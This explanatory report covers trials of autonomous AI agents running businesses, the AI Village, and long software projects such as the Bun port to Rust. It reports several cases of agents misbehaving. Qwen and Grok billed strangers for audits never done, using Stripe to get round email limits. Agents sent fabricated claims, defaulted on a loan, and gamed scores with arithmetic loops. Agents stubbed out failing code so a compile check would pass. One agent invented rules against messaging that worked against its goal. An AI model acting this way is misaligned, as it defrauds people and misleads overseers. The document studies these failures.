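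Qwen first sent project owners free reports. When its email provider limited how much it could send, Qwen bought a subscription to a second provider, which blocked it too. Stripe automatically emails customers when a seller issues an invoice, and those emails didn't count towards Qwen's limits. So Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, for audits that they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok sent another $81 of invoices for the same reason. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents once it learned what they were doing, and voided the invoices.

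Qwen's plan is an uncomfortable example of subgoal formation. When the agent met an obstacle, it found another channel that would reach the same people and used it. An employee who did this would face questions about fraud. The prompt also gave Qwen a direct incentive, because it mentioned only money.

Almost every agent paused its own run for most of the 72 hours, choosing how long each pause lasted. Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours without a break. Waiting is reasonable after sending an offer, since a reply can take a day, and it saves model fees. But an agent may also pause because it has run out of ideas, and pausing for over half the trial looks more like giving up than patience. In MerchantBench, Kimi K2.6 similarly stopped working on a store it could still have improved.

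### Fifteen invented businesses

Andon Labs ran the largest trial of this kind, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which came out around the start of December 2026. In it, AI models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The results cover 15 businesses, five each by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them lost money.

| Maker of the model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Businesses with a sale |
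|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Anthropic | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | 4 of 5 |
| Google | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | 1 of 5 |

SnipVote, a news digest with machine-written summaries, reports in *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) that each business started with $1,000 and the trial lasted 77 hours. It names GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The average losses it reports match Andon Labs' figures. But it describes Fable as the only model to earn revenue, although ClearLoad, one of the Google businesses, made a sale, so its other details need some caution.

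If SnipVote identified the models correctly, weakness on other tasks can't explain the losses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had recently taken first place on a widely used index of general ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credited Astra with very high intelligence but very low wisdom, and complained that it struggles to work out what a user wants. It is probably harder to work out what a potential customer wants than what a user who has typed a request wants.

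Some agents seem to have chosen businesses that could deliver quickly, judging by the names Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and DayRun Print. That makes sense for a seller with about three days to earn anything. Santa Picked Up made four sales and was presumably a Christmas business, so a longer trial might not have helped it much.

Anthropic's advantage in sales is probably real. Five of the 15 businesses sold something, and if those five had been distributed at random, a single maker would have had four or more of them only about 5% of the time. The ranking by loss is less certain. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for half of the Anthropic businesses' losses, and without it their average loss would be $127.50. The $113 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about 1.3 times its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. The $167 gap between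 Google and OpenAI is about three times its standard error.

### Why doing nothing wins

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all 15 businesses. OpenAI's agents came closest to leaving the money untouched, and none of them sold anything. SnipVote attributes their small losses to avoiding adverts and sales altogether, though that may be too strong, since one of them still lost $254.

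Anthropic's Fable agents took in $698, according to SnipVote. Their combined loss of $1,013 implies that they spent about $1,711, or $342 per business, and recovered about 41 cents of each dollar. OpenAI's agents spent about $89 per business and recovered nothing. OpenAI's agents lost less money per business, but Anthropic's were better at finding customers, which an owner would need from the agent in the long run.

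A short trial creates this conflict because costs come before revenue. In a hypothetical example, one agent does nothing. A second spends $200 in the first three days and then earns $10 a day. A third also spends $200, but attracts no customers and keeps paying $5 a day for adverts.

| Agent | After 3 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Slow starter | −$200 | +$70 | +$670 |
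| Bad idea | −$200 | −$335 | −$635 |

After three days, a business that is slow to start looks the same as one built on a bad idea, and both score below doing nothing. Only a longer trial can tell the two businesses apart. Doing nothing can also be the right decision. An agent that looks at the market, finds no idea worth $200 and keeps the money has shown good judgement, but it gets the same score as an agent that never looked.

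More time might not have made all of these businesses profitable. In CEO-Bench, a simulation by Princeton researchers, an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, and costs arrive well before revenue, as in these trials. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, most models went bankrupt even with that much time, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them.

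### What a fair score would count

A more useful measure of an agent's profit would be

net = T − S − M − H

where T is takings from customers the agent didn't pay, S is what the agent spent, M is the cost of running the model, and H is the cost of the people who helped it. The restriction on T matters because Grok paid itself $5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pay testers to buy its app. For Bottleneck Labs' second trial, T was zero, S was about $360 and M was about $2,800, so the seven agents lost roughly $3,160 before anyone counted the staff's time. Model fees made up 89% of that loss.

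The losses in the Andon Labs trial probably leave out model fees. Exhibit Volume lost only $18 in the whole trial, while Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $400 of model time in 72 hours. If the fees in the Andon Labs trial were close to that, they would exceed the average loss of every maker's businesses and could change how the makers rank.

A test that scores profit also needs rules about how the agent earns it. If one stranger had paid Qwen's $599 invoice, the payment would have more than covered an average agent's share of the trial's costs, about $451. Qwen would then probably have ranked first by profit, even though it had billed people for nothing. Bottleneck Labs was right to step in and prevent this, but the final score of zero therefore partly reflects the researchers' decisions.

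Repeating each trial would reduce the role of luck. With 20 businesses per maker instead of five, and the same spread of results, the standard error of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would halve to about $44. Andon Labs also used five runs per model in its simulated Vending-Bench 2, but each run covered a full year of the same business. In the real trial, every business was different, so a bad result could come from a poor idea or from poor execution of a good one. Giving several models the same idea would help separate these causes.

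Neither the Andon Labs nor the Bottleneck Labs results include people doing the same job, which is the most important omission. If ten people with $1,000 and a laptop also sold almost nothing in 77 hours, the trial would mainly show how hard it is to start a business in that time, but if half of them made a profit, it would show a gap in the agents' abilities. Novices in MerchantBench did far better than any agent, but only in a simulated shop.

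A person would also have an easier time online than an agent. For Black Friday week in 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave two shopping agents a credit card and let them buy from large American retailers. One retailer blocked all 158 of their requests, and another let through three of nearly 150, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. The bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, and Dentsu's staff had to clear them by hand. Such barriers lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its business sense. But they affect whether an agent could run a business today, so a fair report would give results both with and without a person to clear them.

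### Claims that agents pay their own way

Several companies describe agents that do much better than this. The most specific claim comes from Skyfall AI, whose agent Steve-001 runs three businesses that the company bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another is still 3% below its level at purchase. These revenue figures leave out the purchase price, running costs and model fees. The percentages also don't show how large the businesses are, since the same growth would turn $500 a month into about $1,140. Because Skyfall bought businesses that already had revenue, Steve-001 didn't have to find the first customers, which is where the agents in the other trials failed.

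Start-ups with almost no staff are a weaker kind of evidence, since a founder usually directs the agents. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) reports on two entrepreneurs whose agent is overseeing the construction of a biotech laboratory, buying instruments and instructing contractors on a budget of about $500,000. The founders supplied the money and passed on what they had learned from building two such laboratories. The same article relays a second-hand account of a company with a drug in animal testing and no employees, where agents reportedly drove the choice of disease and the trial design. If accurate, this is impressive evidence of subgoal formation, though a drug at that stage costs money and doesn't yet bring in revenue.

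Less favorable accounts come from people with less commercial interest in the results. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), a log written by an AI persona, describes three agents and a human founder who approves any action that would be hard to undo. By 15 October, still in its first weeks, the project had no revenue and nobody on its waiting list, and it had needed to remove made-up statistics. A self-published log is weak evidence, though there is little reason to invent such poor results.

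Andon Labs' office vending machines have the best claim to being self-funding. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that its staff may help with orders and physical work such as restocking when an agent asks, and that they charge the agent a fee. Fortune (2026) therefore overstates the case when it describes the machine at Anthropic as a business that an agent runs entirely on its own, "with no human input". The fee is sensible because it puts part of the cost of human help into the agent's own accounts. This makes the recovery in Project Vend's profit margins real progress, but a self-funding agent would also have to cover its model fees and the time of everyone who supervised it.

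None of these cases documents an agent earning enough to cover its own costs. Luna's sales at Andon Market roughly matched the bill for running Luna, before counting rent, wages or stock. An OpenLife agent earned $5 from its book of essays, a third of its daily allowance. Agents in the AI Village have raised money for charity, but not to keep themselves running.

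## The AI Village, where agents pursue open goals for months

Agents in the AI Village get weeks, and sometimes months, to pursue a single goal, whereas Andon Labs gave its 15 invented businesses 77 hours to find customers. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, the British non-profit Sage runs the project, and anyone can watch the agents work online. Since April 2025, the goals have included raising money for charity, reducing global poverty and running a YouTube channel.

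Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account, lasting memory and access to a shared group chat. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. Before each action, the model sees its instructions, its own notes, recent messages and a screenshot, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. At the start, four agents ran for two hours a day. By summer 2026, 27 agents ran for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, an outside observer.

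The organisers post a new goal every week or few weeks, then typically send one to four more messages a week. They also put a reminder of the current goal in each agent's instructions, so the Village doesn't test whether an agent would remember its assignment unaided. But each agent has to keep track of its own plans, its accounts and what it has learned about its tools.

Most of the published evidence comes from the organisers, who choose which incidents to write about. Language models write the project's timeline summaries. These summaries carry a warning about inaccuracies, so they are better evidence of what happened than of why. Researchers can check these accounts against more than a year of released transcripts.

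### What the agents achieved in 2025

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers gave 16 goals to 19 models between April and December 2025. The table combines her figures with the timeline on AI Digest, Sage's website. The hours listed are how long the Village ran.

| Goal | Hours | Result | Could viewers help in the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | 66 | $1,984 | Yes |
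| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 48 | 23 guests in a San Francisco park | Yes |
| Sell merchandise in competing shops | 31 | About $200 in sales | For part of the time |
| Run an experiment on people | 36 | 39 of the 126 responses needed | No |
| Reduce global poverty | 46 | A website for checking eligibility for benefits | No |

Viewers helped a lot with the first two goals by getting stuck agents moving again and giving most of the donations. Free pizzas also appeared while the agents were working out how to order some for their event. During the merchandise competition, however, trolls among the viewers tricked the agents into believing stories about surging "squirrel stocks".

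Tekofsky lists the merchandise sales among the results that agents achieved without people in the chat, but by her chronology the chat closed midway through that goal. The experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it is a clearer case of agents working nearly alone. The agents recruited 39 participants but never built the different conditions they meant to compare, so there was no control group and the answers couldn't settle the question. The organisers also had to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

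The agents promoted their benefits website by writing to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection, according to Kozobarich. The agents treated the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful and saved it to memory to mention in later messages. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

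Across this goal and the next one, which was to build a popular puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims, though only dozens reached a real address. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The summaries may omit some intentions, but the agents apparently made many false claims without planning to. Monitoring their reasoning for signs of lying would have missed those.

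Newer models did better during the year. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 did neither. The fairest comparisons are between agents that worked on the same goal at the same time. In a chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 got through 15 matches and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through eight. These figures measure pace rather than skill, and only agents that let a chess program choose their moves won by checkmate.

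### A week in which agents chose their own goals

On 8 December 2025, the organisers told every agent to choose a new goal for the week and suggested clearing its email inbox as a side task. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) lists the results. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the side task their main project, so they followed a suggestion more than they chose a goal. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a live dashboard of the Village's activity. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged emails with people about philosophy, including AI consciousness. Claude Opus 4.1 had similarly written philosophy in the earlier experiment that left agents without a task.

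The two Google agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, began by cataloguing faults in their computers in an "Atlas of Friction", under names such as "The Toast Blockade". On the second day, Binksmith, who directs the project, told the agents that their own input mistakes caused nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the atlas as a waste of time. It then tried for two and a half days to get one file from another agent by email, shared drive and command line, until Gemini 3 Pro sent it in 24 pieces through the chat.

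Agents in the Village had behaved this way before. They spent much of an earlier free week, in August, documenting faults that were probably their own mistakes. During a debate tournament in September, they kept reporting faults although Binksmith had repeatedly told them to get on with the debates, and 48% of the faults they reported could not be reproduced.

The agents had no trouble finding projects, which fits the other evidence on free choice, but they had more trouble telling whether a project rested on a mistake. The two Gemini agents' catalogue of computer faults would have been useful if the faults were real, but the agents built it without establishing that they were.

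### Two fundraisers, a year apart

For the Village's first anniversary in April 2026, the organisers repeated its opening goal of raising money for charity. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) explains that they used a small group to resemble the four agents of 2025. The group was made up of the strongest model from each leading developer and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents were far more capable than their predecessors but raised about a quarter as much.

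| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Viewers | Could talk to the agents and help them | Could only watch |
| Novelty | First fundraiser run by AI agents | Many people already used agents at work |
| Writing to strangers | Agents contacted people directly | Rules against unsolicited messages |
| Charities | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |

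AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) gives the organisers' explanation. Most of the 2025 donors had been following the agents, and fewer people were excited to follow them in 2026, partly because viewers could no longer join the chat and the novelty had worn off. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The organisers call the Village a field experiment that doesn't allow neat comparisons, and the models, audience, rules and charities all changed. The campaign's donation page (AI Village, 2026) shows $505 from only 16 supporters, so one more gift of $500 would have nearly doubled the total.

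The agents are probably partly to blame. They made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which rarely have money to give. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The rules may have contributed, since agents need approval to write to strangers but not to other AIs. The agents also worried that people wouldn't trust an AI-run appeal, and Kozobarich observed that they put more effort into making donations verifiable than into finding donors.

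The agents also misjudged how well they were doing. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro announced that the appeal had reached $235 and beaten the previous year's figure. The $232 may have covered part of the 2025 campaign, but that campaign's total was more than eight times as high. An agent that wrongly believes it has met its goal has less reason to change its approach.

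### Later goals in 2026

Without a final score, some agents aimed for quantity. In May, they uploaded so many videos on the first day of a YouTube goal that the organisers stopped them, according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). The agents then began to review one another's work, and GPT-5.5 held back its videos all week over concerns about quality. In June, when the goal was to reduce global suffering, the strongest agents built a first-aid guide that also works offline. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that agents in the other room meanwhile ran millions of arithmetic loops to raise an "impressiveness" score, until Binksmith intervened.

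The longest goal ran from 6 July to 6 November, for 742 hours. Each agent received its own quantity to maximise, such as followers on a social site. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures and publicly retracted its own near-misses. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept inventing figures, which other agents corrected in the shared chat. An agent running a shop alone would not have this benefit. The number of conjectures shows that Opus 5 kept working for months, but it is little evidence of how hard or important they were.

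In another incident that year, Claude Opus 4.6 acquired a small amount of resources by receiving a loan on a prediction-market website and deciding not to repay it, according to floomf2653 in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a post about such a loan, which was 5,000 units of play money that the borrower bet on tennis. The agent obtained something nobody had assigned to it, but a human who defaulted this way would soon find it hard to borrow again.

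On 11 November, the agents began a census of the world's AI agents, with a live map.

### How memory kept both a project and a false belief

Every 40 actions, the Village's harness prompts each agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with this note added to its old ones, and condenses the notes when they grow too long. The notes carry over from one goal to the next. Kozobarich observes that this process preserves conclusions but can lose the reasoning and doubts behind them.

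Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and has one of the longest histories in the Village. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that, after Binksmith's correction in December, it wrote in its memory that the faults it had named had come from its own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its notes on the same episode that it had debunked the faults itself through careful testing, and it did not mention Binksmith.

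By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had come to believe that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. In a week when other agents were finishing old text-adventure games, it finished none and recorded 58 supposed attacks. On 22 June, the organisers asked the other agents to help, and they suggested two simple tests: fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory that day, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in its memory a week later. By then it was blaming bugs instead of an enemy, but it was no better at its tasks. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile updated in November, says the retraction "didn't hold for long".

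The same kind of memory also helped Gemini persist with a project. During the long summer goal it wrote a serial novel. Its command line didn't work, so it pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 edited and published them. The novel passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October, and Gemini then moved on to two more novels and a book of poems. It kept the same purpose and the same workaround for four months. But it had help from the goal reminder in its instructions and from Claude, which corrected the numbering and caught duplicate titles. Gemini also had trouble deciding when a piece was finished, and rewrote one poem at least 23 times.

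An agent that starts a new session can't remember how it reached its earlier conclusions, so a false belief in its notes looks as settled as a useful working method. The method kept the novel going, but the false belief gave the agent an explanation for every misclick, so the agent was less likely to run the test that would have disproved it.

Rewriting can also change what a note means. Gemini 3.1 Pro once made a note to avoid some discussion threads because agents there were only talking to themselves. When it later shortened its memory, it turned this note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

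A longer record doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to the AI Village organisers' post of August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document the Village, but many of the memories in it are distorted or missing. The same post describes an OpenAI agent, GPT-5.6 Luna (not the Luna that manages a shop in San Francisco), whose goal was to reach out to other agents. It filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone, which were stricter than the organisers' instructions and worked against that goal.

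### How far the results generalise

Tekofsky describes the Village as an existence proof, which shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. The Village normally runs one copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's memories. During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated errors in its notes and came to expect more of them. A fresh copy might have developed the same expectation, or it might have just listed its products.

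The agents also influence one another. While planning the 2025 event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed it and spent more than eight hours on it. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude agents stop attempting tasks because the Gemini agents had convinced them that their computers were broken. Sharing information can also help. In a week of computer games, agents copied one another's choice of game and scored higher than agents that the organisers later ran without a shared chat. When the organisers ran a single agent on a few of the Village's goals, it was usually about as effective as the whole group. A model's results in the Village may therefore understate or overstate what it can do alone.

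Clumsy computer use also lowers the results, particularly for models from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. That failure shows little about whether it could run a shop through software that didn't need a mouse.

The organisers checked whether their harness was holding agents back by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This informal comparison suggests that the general design was not a major handicap, though a harness built for one particular task could still do better. Each copy also kept its own notes, so the result is weak evidence that differences in those notes had little effect on competence. The same comparison would be more informative for Gemini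 2.5 Pro, whose notes seem to have harmed it the most.

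## Long software and research work by deployed agents

Programmers who use tools such as Claude Code sometimes want an agent to work for days, but its context fills up long before then. The Village's organisers face the same problem, but programmers have an advantage because their agent can test its notes by running the program. If it has noted that the login page works, it can open the page to check.

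### How work survives a cleared context

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to work done by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Harnesses pass the work on in several ways.

The simplest method is compaction, which summarises old material and helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But a long project needs many summaries, each made from the last, so facts can get lost along the way. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, such as why nobody should rename a certain function, the chance that it survives 20 rounds is only 36% (0.95^20).

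A progress file avoids this loss if the agent only adds to it. The agent records what it did and what should come next, then reads the file at the start of the next session. Programmers also have version history, usually through a program called Git, which stores each saved change (a *commit*) with a short message. In a new session, the agent can read these messages to learn what happened and undo a change that broke something. A handover document can set out the project's rules for agents that join partway through.

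Finally, the harness can divide a project among many agents working at once, so that each needs only a small part of it in its context. This reduces the need for memory, but the agents have to avoid undoing one another's work.

These records differ in how much an agent must take on trust when it starts a new session. A summary or progress file contains claims that may be wrong, whereas saved code is the work itself and can be tested to see whether it still runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed in a saboteur for weeks partly because the saboteur was only a claim in a file. Zhang and colleagues list reliance on the context window for memory among the main bottlenecks of current agents, and favour lasting workspaces with files and logs that an agent can consult.

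### Anthropic's harness, step by step

Anthropic's harness of November 2025 uses two roles, and the same model can fill both with different prompts. It works as follows:

1. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer, only prepares the project. According to ZhiKe AI, in *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, it writes a script that sets up the software, starts a progress file and makes the first commit. It also writes a list of more than 200 features, as Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* explains, with a mark for whether each one passes its tests.
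2. Every later session begins by reading the progress file and the Git history, then runs the script and a quick check of the program. Without this, agents spent their time rereading the code and guessing what was finished, or built new features on top of a program that was already broken.
3. The session picks one unfinished feature. Earlier agents had tried to build the whole product at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving undocumented code that didn't work.
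4. The agent tests the feature from start to finish, as a user would. Agents had been marking features as complete when small tests of separate parts passed but the whole didn't work.
5. The agent commits the code, updates the notes and stops. The next session repeats the process until every feature on the list passes. Before there was a list, a later session would see a lot of finished work and declare the project done.

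The teaching site JR Academy recommends preventing agents from changing the feature list itself, since an agent could shorten it to finish early. According to AI Engineer's account of a conference talk, Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

The initializer forms subgoals in a limited sense by turning a one-line request into 200 concrete aims. However, the requests in the talk were for a browser or for copies of the office products Slack and Salesforce. Anyone who has used Slack can list what a copy should do, so the initializer is closer to describing a known product than to deciding what is worth building.

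Some parts of a harness become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up a task too early as it approached its context limit, a habit some people call "context anxiety". When a model stops can therefore depend on how much context it has left as well as on the state of the work. Anthropic added context resets to the harness so that the model started afresh instead of hurrying. It says the assumption behind the resets had gone stale when it used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5.

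Osmani's view in *Long-running Agents* is that a programmer can build a working version of the basic pattern in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of what Google and Anthropic sell is the work of making it secure and able to recover from faults.

### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun to Rust is one of the best-documented long projects that agents have carried out. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the code can run.

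Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code and, for much of the work, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner set the goal and the method, which was to translate the code file by file and keep its behaviour the same. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a porting guide from the discussion. Another workflow produced a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory, for other agents to consult. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

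For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. If every file went through all four steps, the first pass took nearly 5,800 agent assignments. The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at that stage.

The next stage relied on the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's workflow saved these to files and divided them among 64 agents. Fixed errors disappeared from the next report, so no agent had to remember or judge what work remained. Agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, so the tests also worked on the Rust version. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

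The port of Bun took 11 days, but no single agent worked on it throughout. The agents relied on the porting guide, error lists, tests and version history to continue the project, and each needed only enough context for its own piece.

### How much Sumner steered

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and telling Claude how to change them. He mostly corrected the process and left the code to the agents. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one folder began to interfere with one another. One set aside unsaved work, another brought it back, and then a command discarded changes. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands involved and split the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents in each.

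Later, some agents met Sumner's requirement that every part of the program compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The compiler had accepted the placeholders, so an automatic check alone would have let the agents move on to the next stage with functions that did nothing.

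The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled successfully but freed memory while another part of the program was still using it. Sumner's examples are evidence that a separate reviewer can find real errors, but they can't show how many it missed.

Success meant passing a test suite that checked whether the new Bun behaved like the old one. But Sumner wanted the port because the old Bun had too many memory bugs, and tests that the old version also passed are a weak guide to whether the new one has fewer. He also chose a literal translation that kept some code outside Rust's safety checks, and planned to reduce the amount later. Users' crash reports over the following months would be better evidence of whether the port reduced memory bugs.

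Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making its models look good. The result is at least in use. In July, Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun.

### What OpenAI measures among its researchers

Bun is a single project that its author chose to describe, but OpenAI has published broader figures on how its own researchers use agents. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

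The rates vary widely by type of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study.

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
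| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At the success rates in the table, agents given 20 monitoring tasks for every 80 coding tasks of the last kind would succeed 36% of the time overall. If researchers later gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would rise to 52%, although the agents had not improved at either. The bias could also run the other way, since OpenAI observed in September that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks than before, which would lower the measured rate.

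OpenAI also grades its own results. The earlier edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, counting only tasks for which it could find a clear outcome. Leaving out unclear cases can change the success rate considerably. If 37 of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

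In the September edition, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method between the two editions, so one set of figures shouldn't be subtracted from the other. But the September successes often involved human help, while the November figures are meant to describe agents working alone.

Researchers also ran many more agents. By October, each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At least part of this growth came from running agents in parallel, since more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four working at once at their busiest. Total hours don't show whether individual agents also ran for longer without supervision.

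### Who chooses what to work on

Most of the work OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents starts from a task a person has defined. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models came from, they credited people with all of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. Researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

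This evidence is weak because it relies on a few people's memories of who thought of what, which may be hard to reconstruct after talking through a problem with an agent. It does fit other researchers' complaint that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing. One of the researchers who still saw themselves as better judges of ideas than agents had no confidence that this would last.

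### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google has released a similar chart of its agents' success, for a single period. Naam combined it with OpenAI's data to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

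Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail of this kind, but METR, an outside group, has looked at Anthropic's internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's partly redacted report, in which METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research work. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

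METR's investigation is more independent than a company's own report, though Anthropic had some key findings redacted. It also addresses a different question, since a laboratory could double its pace with agents that need a person every 20 minutes if each person can direct enough of them.

### Why a machine check matters so much

The gap between Naam's 16 minutes and an 11-day project comes largely from what happens after an agent fails. Repeated attempts help an agent whose work can be checked, just as they help an attacker. If each attempt is independent and has only a 25% chance of success, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct result, and a reliable check shows which one to keep. Without a check, the owner has to take the first result, which is wrong three times out of four. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a job may do so every time.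 But unreliable steps can still add up to a reliable project if the check is trustworthy and failed attempts are easy to undo.

Bun met these conditions unusually well. The compiler and the tests checked each piece of work automatically, and Git could restore earlier code. Sumner had to notice inadequate code that the compiler accepted, such as the empty placeholders.

Tasks that can be tested automatically aren't necessarily easy for agents. OpenAI's agents did worst at writing code for running models, which programmers can at least partly test, and did well at answering technical questions, which usually have no automatic test. Automatic tests matter most when an owner wants to chain many tasks together without reading each result.

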